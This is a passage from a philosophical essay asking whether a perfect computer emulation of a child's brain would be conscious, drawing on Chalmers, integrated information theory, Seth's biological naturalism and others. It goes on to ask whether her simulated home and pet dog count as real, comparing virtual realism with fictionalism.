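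So a supporter of the argument can't accept silicon but reject a billion people with radios merely because the second system is strange. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) likewise rejects odd systems when their parts don't do the necessary causal work, but never just for being unfamiliar. Opponents see the radio case as evidence that the argument proves too much, but an intuition about it is no more reliable than one about Searle's water pipes.

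The case matters to the parents because their daughter's emulation doesn't run on one chip per neuron. Processors work through the model, reading stored values and writing new ones. Chalmers reaches a similar arrangement by having the tiny people take over one another's jobs and keep written records of each neuron's state, until a single clerk does everything. This is very close to Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers thinks that if the records still affect one another in the original pattern, the experience remains and belongs to the whole system, not to the clerk. The clerk only passes causes along, and changing one record would still change the right others, though a reader who accepted the chips might well hesitate at this step.

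### Whether anything else can do a neuron's job

Some critics argue that a chip could not replace even one neuron, because only a living cell could take in and send out everything a neuron does. Neurons respond to hormones and release neuropeptides as well as firing, and no silicon part could copy them in every respect. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions that a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being would breathe out silicon dioxide, the main component of sand, instead of carbon dioxide.

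The chip has to match a neuron only in the respects that affect what the rest of the brain does. If slow chemical signals make a difference, the engineers have to include them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the complaint about neglected brain chemistry may therefore only restrict which programs would work, not rule out conscious computers in general.

In an earlier version of his paper, Mogensen (2024) cites a more specific objection from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that it would be seriously difficult to get neurons and silicon parts to interact properly while keeping the organisation the same. If partly replaced brains can't exist, the argument loses the intermediate cases it depends on. A complete emulation wouldn't have this problem, because it contains no living cells for its parts to interact with. Chalmers also thinks that gradual replacement must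 be possible between *some* pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for organisation to determine experience in those systems and nowhere else.

He replies to the more radical critics that the principle is conditional. Anything with a brain's organisation would be conscious, even if only living tissue can have that organisation. This defends the principle, but the parents still need to know whether the laboratory's computer has that organisation, so for them the argument is only as strong as the evidence on the emulation's fidelity.

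### The emulated girl was never half silicon

An argument about gradual change might seem irrelevant to the emulated girl because nobody replaced her neurons one at a time.

But Chalmers uses the gradual series to compare possible brains, and he doesn't need anyone to live through it. If the brain at the end of the series is conscious because of its organisation, then so is anything else with the same organisation in the same state, however it came about. To block this step, an opponent would have to say that the past affects experience directly, and not just through the traces it has left in the brain. The half-silicon girl's pain would then depend partly on events that made no difference to anything now inside her head. Chalmers admits that the switch can't rule this out, since flipping it doesn't change anybody's past, but he sees little reason to believe it. (Whether the emulated girl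 is the *same* child is another matter, and history may count for much more there.)

Chalmers leaves a similar gap for speed. Some of the largest brain simulations run a hundred times too slowly, and the surgeons couldn't wire a circuit that slow into a living brain. But they could do the experiment with a slowed-down brain, which leaves at most the possibility that speed alone changes what an experience is like. Chalmers thinks it would be odd if speed did this when nothing else does.

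### A newborn can't be wrong about her pain

The case against fading depends on a subject who can judge her own experience. An eight-year-old girl can tell a sting from an itch and red from pink, and the argument requires nothing subtler. *Development of emergent processes and threshold of consciousness with levels of processing*, a study of visual experience in children aged 5 to 12, notes that research on how conscious perception develops after infancy is scarce, but there is little doubt that an eight-year-old can tell when her knee hurts.

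A newborn has no opinion about whether her pain is sharp or faint. If surgeons replaced half of her neurons and her pain faded, she would go on crying just as hard, but she wouldn't be mistaken, because crying isn't a belief. The girl halfway through the replacement was hard to believe in because she was so wrong about her own experience, and that objection doesn't apply to a baby. The switch loses its force for the same reason. Babies do react when a picture changes colour, but a baby wouldn't react to the switch, because her organisation stays fixed, and her not reacting wouldn't be a failed judgement.

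The objection to sudden loss still applies to babies as much as to adults, because it concerns jumps in the laws of nature. Gradual fading remains possible for newborns, and the best argument against it is indirect. Suppose that organisation determines experience in everyone old enough to describe it. Someone who denied this for babies would have to say that silicon can support pain in an eight-year-old but not in a newborn. An emulated newborn who grew up normally would then start to feel things at about the age when she could talk about them, and only that ability would explain the change. Chalmers similarly thinks it would be very odd if organisation determined the experiences people were attending to but not those at the edge of attention.

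This is an argument from simplicity, and it is weaker than the original. It also shows at most that the emulation would be as conscious as the biological newborn was, so if newborns aren't conscious, a perfect copy of one wouldn't be either.

In *Consciousness in the cradle*, Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023) describe two views of when consciousness begins. On one view, it requires mental abilities that are unlikely to develop before a child's first birthday. On the other, it begins at or near birth, or perhaps in the last three months of pregnancy. They favour an early start. Since babies can't report their experiences, they look for several signs that accompany consciousness in adults and appear in babies at about the same age.

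One such sign is the brain's response to a break in a pattern of sounds. A baby repeatedly hears four identical tones followed by a different one, until she should expect the different tone. Then she hears five identical tones. To register this as a surprise, her brain has to track the pattern across whole sequences. Awake adults show a characteristic late brain response to the change, but comatose patients don't. Passos-Ferreira reports in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* that researchers have found similar responses in awake newborns in their first week. Brain scans of newborns also show immature versions of networks that accompany awareness in adults.

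The evidence about when infants become conscious is mixed. In adults, a ring of dots shown just after an object can stop them from consciously seeing the object, probably by interrupting feedback within the visual system. The ring doesn't have this effect on infants under seven months. This may be because they lack the feedback, which, according to several theories, is necessary for consciousness. Passos-Ferreira still thinks the case for newborn consciousness is strong. Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, more cautiously say that consciousness is likely by five months, if not earlier. Taylor and Bremner, in *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness*, like the method but note that other signs suggest consciousness begins late.

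Opinion among researchers has moved towards the early view. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) questioned 247 people who had registered for two conferences on the subject. Of these, 75% said that newborns are typically conscious and 9% said that they aren't. While 87% said that newborns have feelings such as pleasure and distress, only 24% said that they have conscious thoughts. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures are a rough guide, but they describe a being that has feelings and doesn't make judgements, which is the kind of being that is a problem for Chalmers's argument.

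None of these tests could show whether an *emulated* newborn was conscious, since a faithful copy would respond to the odd tone either way. The evidence about pain is weak even for living babies. Surgeons quite often operated on infants without anaesthetic as late as the 1980s. Frohlich and Bayne say there is still no well-confirmed way to tell whether a young infant is in pain or her nervous system is merely registering damage. Anyone who accepted organisational invariance would have to be equally unsure whether her emulation was in pain.

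## The arguments that a mind needs the right physical make-up

In the replacement argument, every silicon chip is a separate object, but the emulated girl's neurons are numbers that a processor updates in turn. Someone could therefore accept that a girl with a silicon brain would feel her grazed knee but deny that the emulated girl would, because they think a mind needs real parts acting directly on one another. Others think silicon is probably the wrong material, because only living things are conscious. If either view is right, the laboratory could run a perfect copy of the girl's brain on an ordinary computer and produce no experience.

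### What integrated information theory measures

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, offers the most exact reason for doubting that an ordinary computer could be conscious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, IIT requires "physical, not merely functional, integration" for consciousness. Tononi starts with experience and asks what a physical system would need in order to have it, whereas most scientists start with the brain and ask which of its activities produce experience.

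Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, list five features that they believe every possible experience has. Suppose the living girl is playing cards at the kitchen table. Her experience exists for her. It is this particular experience and not another. It is a single whole, so she doesn't see the left half of the table in one experience and the right half in another. It has a border, since it includes the table but not the wall behind her head. And it has a structure, in which a red heart is on a card and the card is in her hand. Tononi and Boly turn each feature into a requirement on the causes and effects inside a physical system. Wholeness, for example, becomes the requirement that the parts affect one another so thoroughly that dividing the system anywhere would destroy some of its causal power.

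Two lamps are enough to illustrate how to measure that loss. Suppose each lamp copies the other's last state, and both are on. They will certainly both be on a moment later. If someone cuts the wire to one lamp, so that it now goes on or off at random, the probability that both will be on drops to one half. In a simplified version of the calculation, the integrated information φ is

φ = *p* × log₂(*p* / *q*) = 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit,

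where *p* is the probability of the next state with the system intact and *q* is its probability after the cut. If each lamp copies its own last state instead, both still stay on, but there is no wire between them to cut. Then *q* equals *p*, φ is zero, and the lamps are two systems and not one.

The full calculation covers causes as well as effects, and it uses whichever of all the possible divisions disrupts the system least. A set of parts that scores higher than every overlapping set is a "complex", and on this theory only complexes are conscious. The theory measures how much consciousness a complex has by another number, Φ, which is a sum over the causal distinctions and relations inside it. Tononi and Boly think a waking person's main complex is probably towards the back of the cortex.

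The theory has some evidence behind it. It offers an explanation for why the cerebellum, a very complicated part of the brain, seems to add nothing to experience, and why experience vanishes in dreamless sleep. It also inspired a test in which doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure the complexity of the electrical response. Tononi and Boly report that patients who can barely follow an object with their eyes nearly always score in the range of conscious people. But other theories can also accept that consciousness accompanies complex brain activity. An accurate emulation of the girl's brain would pass the same test if the engineers simulated the pulse, so IIT's case against the emulation being conscious depends entirely on the hardware.

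### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

Because φ depends on how parts are physically connected, two systems can behave identically but differ in what they experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three networks of three units each that respond identically to every input and even go through equivalent sequences of internal states. One is a complex with a rich causal structure, another is a complex with a poorer one, and the third has a φ of zero and splits into two smaller systems.

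Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply this reasoning to a computer that simulates another system. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), which presents the same example, the simulated system consists of four logic gates, simple components that each switch on or off depending on their inputs. The computer has 117 gates and reproduces the behaviour of the four exactly.

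The four gates form a single complex with a φ above zero and many causal relations. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Some of its parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a φ above zero, but their causal structures are trivial and would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. Tononi and Boly add that the result holds for computers of any size, with or without a robot body. If they are right, the laboratory's computer would feel no more when running the emulation of the girl than when running accounting software.

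This requirement is stricter than Chalmers's conditions for running a program, which the emulation could meet as long as changing one stored value changed the right others. For Tononi, it isn't enough for one part to influence another eventually, through shared circuits. In *Consciousness* (2014), he and the neuroscientist Christof Koch suspect that a computer running a brain simulation would break up into many tiny complexes, because each component in a digital circuit connects to only a few others.

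Tononi's followers allow that a silicon brain could be conscious. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical causal structure were very similar to that of a natural brain. So the girl whose surgeons swapped her neurons for well-connected chips might keep her pain, but she would lose it at the later step, when a single clerk takes over from the chips.

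*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to attack this part of IIT. On IIT, if surgeons moved the chips' work into software bit by bit, the girl would keep complaining about her knee while her experience disappeared. Tononi can answer the objection that her experience would change abruptly at an arbitrary step better than most opponents of functionalism can. A complex is whichever set of parts scores highest, so a tiny change can alter which set that is, just as one vote can change the winner of an election. He still has to accept that the girl would insist she was in pain when she no longer was.

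### A conscious ring of lamps

The best-known criticism of IIT comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who showed in 2014 that a large, simple grid of logic gates could have an enormous Φ. Tononi agreed that such a grid could be conscious. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson admired Tononi's consistency but thought the prediction was a good reason to reconsider the theory. He found it especially odd that a two-dimensional grid of gates would have experience but a line of gates would not.

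Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, has since proved something similar for a ring. Each unit takes input from itself and its next two neighbours clockwise, and switches on if an odd number of the three are on. When the ring has 40 units and all of them are on, Φ is at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. Every unit then stays on, because three is an odd number. A ring of 40 lamps connected in this way, all simply staying lit, would therefore count as a single conscious being.

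Tononi and Boly reply that intuition is a poor guide to what is conscious. They point out that much of the back of the cortex is organised like a set of grids, and that interfering with it can change or abolish a person's experience of space. This is evidence that grids matter in a working brain, but not that a grid can have an experience by itself. Someone who already doubts the theory still has little reason to believe that it can.

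Critics also object that IIT can't be tested. Mathematicians have shown that a network without feedback can reproduce the behaviour of one with feedback. According to IIT, only the network with feedback could be conscious, but no behavioural experiment would distinguish the two. Doerig and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the theory must be either false or untestable. Tononi and Boly answer that this objection treats consciousness as a kind of behaviour from the start. In their view, scientists should test the theory on people, who know what they are experiencing, and then extend it to other systems. That is reasonable, but the extension to computers would still be unconfirmed. Functionalists can't check whether an emulation has experiences either.

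The most useful functionalist reply, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, shares IIT's focus on a system's own causal structure but questions whether its parts should be individual hardware elements. A more natural part might be a combination of many elements, such as the circuits that together hold and update the state of one of the girl's modelled neurons.

The paper also challenges the rule that a system can be conscious at only one scale, the one where integration is greatest. Without this rule, the computer might have an experience at the scale of the modelled neurons, regardless of what its transistors were doing. Tononi derives the rule from the claim that every experience has a definite border. The girl's view of the kitchen has a border, but it is hard to see why that would prevent one machine from supporting experiences at two scales. Nobody has settled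 which scale matters, and the answer could reverse what the theory implies about the emulated girl.

IIT also leaves unclear how conscious an emulated newborn would be, because it is unclear about living newborns. In very young rodents, small modules of the cortex are active before they connect to one another, and Tononi and Boly infer that no complex with a high Φ can exist there yet. They expect consciousness to grow as the connections mature, and think something similar may happen in humans. On this view, even a perfect copy of a newborn's brain on suitable hardware might experience much less than a copy of an eight-year-old's.

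### Brains that have to stay alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, unlike Tononi, thinks that being alive probably matters for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Searle introduced the term "biological naturalism" for a somewhat different claim, that conscious states are higher-level features of the brain's biology.

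Seth begins by questioning whether anyone could separate what a brain does from what it is. Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same result on any working machine, but brains evolved under no such requirement. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes straight through cell membranes, so a replacement part would have to detect it in a huge number of places. Some of a neuron's firing also seems to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the same electrical pulse may both carry a signal and help maintain the cell.

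Something similar can happen in electronics when circuits don't have to follow a tidy design. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components were in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. A copy based only on such a chip's wiring diagram would miss part of how the chip worked.

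Some computer scientists call a computation "mortal" if it is inseparable from its hardware and so dies with it. Ordinary software is "immortal", but it needs constant error correction to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, and this uses energy. Brains use so little energy that, on this argument, any computations they perform must be mortal. The philosopher Wang Huaping applies the idea to mind uploading and argues that consciousness depends on energy-consuming processes in one particular physical system, which no abstract copy can reconstruct. A functionalist can reply that an ordinary computer could simulate a mortal computation, including its quirks. Seth answers that the simulation would go through different steps and might not be exact, but he leaves open whether that would matter.

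All of this makes a brain hard to copy, but it doesn't show that a copy would feel nothing. To argue that, Seth has to connect life to experience, and he does so through prediction. On a popular theory of perception, the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't fit. It does the same with signals from inside the body, but mainly to control the body. When the girl stands up, her blood pressure has to rise for a moment or she will faint. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because they are part of how the brain keeps the body within safe limits.

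He then follows the work of staying alive down to single cells. A cell uses its metabolism, the chemistry that turns food into energy and materials, to rebuild itself continually and maintain its own boundary. A car factory produces cars and not more factory, and a computer produces outputs and not more computer. Seth connects the cell's self-maintenance to the brain's predictions through the "free energy principle". Free energy, *F*, is a quantity that is never lower than the surprise in an organism's sensory signals:

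*F* ≥ −log *p*(*s*),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the organism's internal model gives to signals *s*. An organism that keeps *F* low will mostly remain in the states it expects to be in, which for a living thing are the states in which it survives. On this account, a cell that maintains itself and a girl who sees a card are both doing versions of the same thing. Seth acknowledges that scientists still dispute the principle's larger claims, including its relation to self-maintenance.

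Bishop and Nasuto make a similar distinction, drawing on the biologist Robert Rosen. In their account, other systems may anticipate events, but only a living system makes and repairs its predictive model through its own metabolism. The emulated girl's brain model also predicts things, but a technician has to replace any memory module holding it that fails.

Seth's account explains well why human feelings are so closely tied to the body. A frightened child's racing heart is part of what being frightened is like for her. However, the explanation would work just as well if the brain only needed the right signals about a heart, which the body simulator could supply. The weakest step in his argument is from the claim that life explains what our experiences are like to the claim that nothing else could have experiences. He admits that his case "is not watertight", and when Nautilus asked him about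 simulated brains, he doubted that they would be conscious but added, "I might be wrong."

### Emulating the metabolism as well

An obvious reply is to copy more of the brain's biology. In *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, O'Connor introduces an interview with Seth by noting that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. If the laboratory does this, each modelled neuron consumes modelled sugar, produces modelled waste and repairs its modelled membrane, and it stops working if the engineers cut off the sugar.

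Seth would say that this still only describes metabolism without doing any, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. How much that matters depends on whether he holds the weak or the strong version of his view, a distinction made in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). On the weak version, consciousness depends on keeping the body in balance by predicting its needs, a function that only living things happen to be able to perform. An engineer could in principle disprove this by building something nonliving that performs it. On the strong version, the function can't be separated from the living material even in theory, so no emulation would be conscious.

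The paper also gives a physical reason for the strong reading. A cell maintains a voltage across its membrane, which creates a very intense electric field. A change in this field alters many of the membrane's thousands of proteins at once, so the cell registers its own condition everywhere at the same time. A processor that updates a list of numbers one after another has nothing equivalent, even if the numbers describe the field correctly. Seth cites the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal that such fields are the physical basis of feeling, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate them in mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell's energy.

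Functionalists can reply that if the field affects when neurons fire, an accurate emulation would include that effect, just as it would include slow chemical signals. If the field has no such effect, losing it could never lead anyone to report a change in experience, and it is hard to see how anyone would learn that it mattered. Lane's supporters can answer that the living field both affects the neurons and is felt, while the emulation only calculates the field's effects. That answer is consistent, but they would still have to explain why a field should feel like something when a calculation with the same effects does not.

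*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* turns this into a general demand that opponents say which feature a computer lacks and what that feature contributes to experience. If metabolism, fields or continuous change are essential, an emulation must reproduce them, and a computer that lacks them fails. Reichert similarly asks which aspects of life matter and why. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. A machine that repaired itself and regulated its own energy might have them without being an organism.

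Seth concedes part of this. He doesn't insist on carbon, and he accepts that what looks like a special property of living material might turn out to be a pattern of organisation at a finer scale. In that case, he says, life would still matter because of that pattern. A functionalist could agree with nearly all of this and ask for a more detailed model. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) similarly recommends treating biological naturalism as a guide to which kinds of processing are crucial, not as a final answer incompatible with functionalism. The remaining disagreement is over whether a model of the finer pattern is enough or the parts themselves have to be there.

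### Meat machines and uploading

Ned Block raises the biological question in a 2025 paper, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* He distinguishes a role from its realiser. Fragility is a role, because a fragile thing breaks when hit. The realiser is the physical structure that makes it break, which is different in a wine glass and a biscuit. Functionalists think consciousness is like fragility, so anything that plays the role has it. Block argues that they have neglected the possibility that consciousness depends on the biological machinery that carries out the brain's computations.

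He points out that someone who judges by roles will find a sophisticated computer a more promising candidate than a very simple animal, while someone who judges by realisers will prefer the animal, which computes little but has neurons that work much as ours do. The emulated girl is an extreme case because she would have every role in an eight-year-old's brain but none of its tissue.

This shows that people use two standards without noticing, but it doesn't show which one is correct. A functionalist can also keep describing the machinery by what it does. An ion channel, for example, is a tiny gate in a neuron's membrane that lets charged particles through when the voltage changes. That is also a functional role, and engineers can model it. Block could insist that the particles themselves are essential, but he would then need to explain why moving ions can produce pain and moving electrons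 cannot. Without such an explanation, his paper gives us good reason to be less confident in functionalism, but only weak reason to believe that the emulated girl feels nothing.

Piccinini (2021), in *The Myth of Mind Uploading*, goes further and challenges three assumptions behind uploading: that engineers can build realistic computer simulations of human brains, that these would have conscious minds like the originals', and that the original minds would survive the process. He considers the first two implausible and the third false. Doubts about realism mostly concern engineering, and survival concerns which child the emulated girl would be, but his doubt about consciousness would apply even to a flawless copy.

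Piccinini accepts that a mind may depend on how a system is organised, but not that this organisation must be a digital computation. Seth illustrates the difference with digestion, which is a function but requires real food. Brains also have continuous features, such as electromagnetic fields and exact timing, and Piccinini thinks that even neurons' computing mixes continuous and discrete signals. A digital computer can only approximate the continuous features and signals in small steps.

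However, the approximation may only need to be finer than the brain's own noise. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* offers a more exact version of this reply. If the difference between two systems' experiences is never more than a fixed multiple of the difference in their organisation, engineers could make the emulated girl's experience as close as they liked to the original's by matching the organisation closely enough. This doesn't answer Piccinini if consciousness needs something truly continuous, or a particular material, because a digital model would lack it however small the steps were. He would then have to explain, as Block does, why consciousness needs that feature.

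### A choice of hardware

The laboratory could avoid some of these objections by running the emulation on "neuromorphic" chips, which work more like a nervous system than ordinary chips do. Some send brief pulses between their components, as neurons do, and others use continuously varying voltages instead of 1s and 0s. A chip of this kind could give each of the girl's neurons its own circuit, with physical connections in place of the synapses.

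Neuromorphic chips would meet Tononi's main objection if their circuits affected one another in the same pattern as the child's neurons. A neuromorphic chip that used one circuit to update thousands of simulated neurons in turn would still face that objection. *Only what exists can cause* does not extend its conclusions to fully neuromorphic computers. Seth thinks that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things. But on the version of his view that he favours, the chips would still lack what matters most, because they would not rebuild themselves.

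Functionalists think the change of hardware makes no difference to what the girl feels. A laboratory that hoped to produce a conscious child would still have good reason to choose such chips, because they would not make the child any less conscious if functionalism is true and might be necessary for her to be conscious if IIT is true. Adding an emulated metabolism to an ordinary computer is less promising. It would help if metabolism affects the brain's organisation in ways that a simpler model misses, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that the hardware's own wiring or chemistry is essential.

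The table gives each view's verdict on whether a perfect copy of the girl's brain would have experiences.

| View | Ordinary computer | Brain-like chips | Ordinary computer with an emulated metabolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's organisational invariance | Yes, if the running model has her brain's organisation | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, and the metabolism matters only if it affects that organisation |
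| Integrated information theory | No | Yes, if the physical connections match her brain's closely enough | No |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Probably not | Doubtful, but more plausible | Probably not, because nothing in the computer is alive |
| Block's "meat machine" possibility, if true | No | No, unless the chips contain the mechanism that matters | No |
| Piccinini's case against uploading | Implausible | Open, because his target is computer simulation | Implausible |

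## Whether the emulated body, home and company are a real environment

If the emulated girl does have experiences, she has them in a house made entirely of data. For her first birthday there, her parents ask the laboratory to add a dog like the spaniel they used to have. It sleeps in the kitchen, steals sausages and fetches a ball in the garden. Her parents may wonder whether they have given her a dog or something more like a film of one.

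Virtual realists hold that virtual objects and events really exist, usually as digital ones. Virtual fictionalists hold that they are fictions, for which the computer supplies the props. Both sides can accept that the girl is conscious, but they disagree about the reality of nearly everything she can see and touch.

### Five marks and a virtual dog

Chalmers is the best-known virtual realist. His book *Reality+* (2022) lists five things people may mean when they call something real. They may mean that it exists, that it can affect other things, that it doesn't depend on anyone's mind, that it is roughly as we believe it to be, or that it is a genuine instance of its kind, like a real Rolex rather than a fake. Koch sets out these five senses in *Chalmers on virtual reality* and then criticizes how Chalmers uses them.

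There is a good case that the virtual dog exists. In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers says that a virtual object is a digital object, which is roughly a data structure, a set of stored values that a running computer maintains. The dog's values might record its position, the colour of its coat and how hungry it is. The engineers can find and measure these values, and Chalmers treats that as a strong sign that something exists.

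The dog also affects other objects. When it knocks a cup off the table, its data structure changes the cup's. Chalmers argues that virtual objects are digital objects because virtual objects seem to have causal powers and only digital objects really have those powers. He also argues from perception. The girl sees the dog through simulated eyes and her mother sees it through a headset, but the same data structure causes both experiences, just as one actor causes the pictures on many televisions. He admits that neither argument is conclusive. A fictionalist can answer that the dog has its powers only within a story, like a wizard in a novel.

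The dog doesn't depend on anyone's mind, as long as the program keeps updating it when the kitchen is empty. Whether it is an illusion depends on what people believe about it. Chalmers calls an object virtually brown if it produces brown experiences under normal conditions for virtual reality, so the dog can be virtually brown even though the circuits that store it aren't brown. The mother knows she is wearing a headset, so she isn't mistaken when she sees the dog as virtually brown and virtually knee-high. The girl would be mistaken if nobody had told her where she was.

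The emulated dog probably fails the fifth test. People who can compare it with animals outside the computer will say that a genuine dog is physical, and Koch reports that Chalmers accepts this. Chalmers calls the result "80% realism" and thinks that is enough for virtual reality to count as genuine reality. Some of the house's contents do better, because a virtual card game is a genuine card game, as a virtual library is a genuine library.

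Chalmers thinks a permanent simulation would be fully real. On his view, if the whole physical universe turned out to be a computer simulation, dogs would still exist, and people would have learned that they are digital. The emulated girl's situation lies between a permanent simulation and ordinary virtual reality. She has no headset to take off, but she remembers a world outside, and people from it visit her most evenings.

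### Props, galaxies and missing details

McDonnell and Wildman (2020), in *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?*, base their fictionalism on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that a fiction is anything that works as a prop by directing people to imagine something, as a broom does when children agree that it is a horse. Fisher, in *Emotion and Ethics in Virtual Reality*, explains how this applies to virtual objects. Realists and fictionalists both accept that the data structures exist. Fictionalists hold that the data, pictures and sounds direct the parents to imagine a dog, but that there is no dog, not even a digital one. McDonnell and Wildman argue that this treats virtual reality like other representational works and describes the experience of using it better than realism does.

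Fictionalism describes the mother's experience quite well. She puts on the headset, throws a ball for the dog and goes home to a house without one. It fits her emulated daughter less well, because the girl doesn't seem to imagine the dog when she trips over it, any more than she imagines the floor. A fictionalist could reply that props direct people to imagine things whether or not they do so, as a novel is still fiction to a reader who takes it for history. But a novel has an author and other readers who know it is fiction, and they settle how it should be read. It is less clear why the practices of people outside the emulation should settle what the kitchen floor is for a child who lives only inside it.

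Strong feelings about a virtual world don't show that the things in it are real. Chalmers discusses a text-based virtual world where one user described sexual assaults on others, and a victim later said that she had wept as she wrote about it. He thinks realism best explains how serious this was. Fisher replies that people are frightened by films and cry over novels without believing in the characters, and that virtual reality provokes stronger reactions partly because users feel present in it and feel that the virtual body is theirs. He also argues that the wrong doesn't depend on virtual objects existing. So if the emulated girl sobbed for a week when the dog died, her grief would be real on either view, but her parents couldn't infer from it that the dog had been real.

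*Virtual Realism* (Beisbart, 2019) opens with ten-year-old Tina, who asks for a cat for Christmas and is disappointed when her parents give her a headset. In it, a virtual cat wanders round a dining room and purrs when she presses a switch. Most people would say she got a headset and no cat of any sort. Her father runs scientific simulations, and Tina points out that if her cat is a real object, he works with real galaxies every day.

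Beisbart thinks she is right. A simulated galaxy is also stored in a computer, has a virtual mass and merges with other virtual galaxies. It may appear only on a flat screen, but astronomers usually look at physical galaxies on screens too, and a programmer could send the simulated one to a headset. Virtual realism therefore seems to imply that the world's computers contain digital galaxies, molecules and markets. Beisbart finds this unreasonable. He proposes instead that the computer describes a fictional model, which contains the galaxy in one case and the cat in the other.

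Chalmers could accept the galaxies. *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020), his reply to Beisbart and other critics, keeps the view that virtual objects are digital ones. But accepting the galaxies makes Beisbart's other complaint more pressing, that Chalmers's realism claims too little. If any data structure with the right label is a virtual cat, a fictionalist who admits that the data exist hardly disagrees with him. Beisbart seems right about the first mark, existence. A row in a spreadsheet also exists, but it couldn't replace a child's pet, so what the dog can do matters more than whether it exists.

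Juul argues that virtual objects can do very little. A virtual calculator adds up, but nobody can use it as a paperweight or open a bottle with it. In one tutorial for programmers, firing a laser at a target consists of two yes-or-no values, one for whether the player has clicked and one for whether she is looking at the target. The program doesn't simulate photons that could scatter off dust. Even if someone added photons, they would lack quantum effects, so Juul concludes that virtual objects are partly fictional however much detail they have. He calls them "half-real" rather than wholly fictional because users really can change the state of the program.

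He doesn't regard this as a fault. Designers choose the features that an activity needs and leave out the rest, which makes games easier to understand than life. But his players stop playing and go home, while the emulated girl lives among these choices all day. Her dog might have a bark and a wet nose but no stomach, and a cupboard might be only a picture of a cupboard. Children also often use things in ways no designer intended, such as wearing a saucepan or testing whether toast floats. If the house copied only the standard uses, she could discover nothing about a saucepan that a programmer hadn't put there.

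### A role-play with a wizard

Koch challenges the checklist itself with an example in which people dress up and act out *The Lord of the Rings*, and a bystander shouts that Gandalf has just saved Frodo's life. The man playing Gandalf exists, he can push people out of the way, he doesn't vanish when the bystander stops thinking about him, and no adult present is under any illusion. Like a virtual dog, he passes the first four marks and fails only the fifth, because he isn't a genuine wizard. But the scene is plainly a fiction, so passing four marks can't be enough to show that something isn't fictional.

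Chalmers replies in *Reality+* that such games are fictions because people are playing roles, not because of anything about virtual worlds. He gives the example of meeting a friend in Second Life, an online world without set goals, where their avatars discuss philosophy, and asks where the fiction is. Koch answers that if the two avatars sit in a café by the beach while a waiter brings them coffee, the conversation is real, but the café, the beach and the coffee are not.

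He also explains how people can make true statements about a fiction. The bystander is asserting that the people in front of her are doing what counts, according to the story, as Gandalf saving Frodo. She isn't pretending to assert something or describing Tolkien's book, and she would have been wrong if the man in the beard had tripped and missed. Koch calls this object-fictionalism. Similarly, when the girl's father reports that the dog has eaten the sausages, he is describing what the data structures did, using a story in which they are a dog and some sausages.

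Koch turns Chalmers's argument about causal powers against him in the same way. Gandalf seems to have certain powers, and the man in the beard is the only one who really has them, but it doesn't follow that the man is Gandalf. This is a good reply, because we can find the real cause of an appearance without knowing whether it is the thing it appears to be.

Koch limits his conclusion to virtual worlds that people visit for a while, and accepts Chalmers's view of permanent simulations for the sake of argument. His conclusion therefore covers people who visit the emulated home, but not an emulated child who lives there permanently.

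| Mark of reality | Man playing Gandalf | Virtual dog, for the visiting parents | Virtual dog, for a child who has always lived inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | Yes, as a man | Yes, as data | Yes, as data |
| Has causal power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent of minds | Yes | Yes, while the program runs | Yes, while the program runs |
| Not an illusion | Yes, for anyone who knows it is a play | Yes, since they know about the headset | Yes, if she believes nothing false about it |
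| Genuine | No | No | Yes, if her word "dog" refers to digital dogs |

Even for the parents, Koch's argument allows much of home life to be real. He accepts that people who talk in a virtual world really talk. By the same reasoning, the girl's mother really does read her a chapter, explain a sum or lose her temper about bedtime, even though the sausages may be fictional.

### A body with nobody in the chair

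People who use avatars often talk as if the avatar's body were their own. *Virtual Selves* gives the examples of a man sitting alone at a computer who says he went up to the professor after class, and a user with quadriplegia who reports having run all the way. It says the obvious interpretation is that such remarks are make-believe, with the figures on the screen as props. Chalmers disagrees. He thinks users of Second Life really have virtual bodies in addition to their physical ones, and that those bodies really are a few virtual metres apart.

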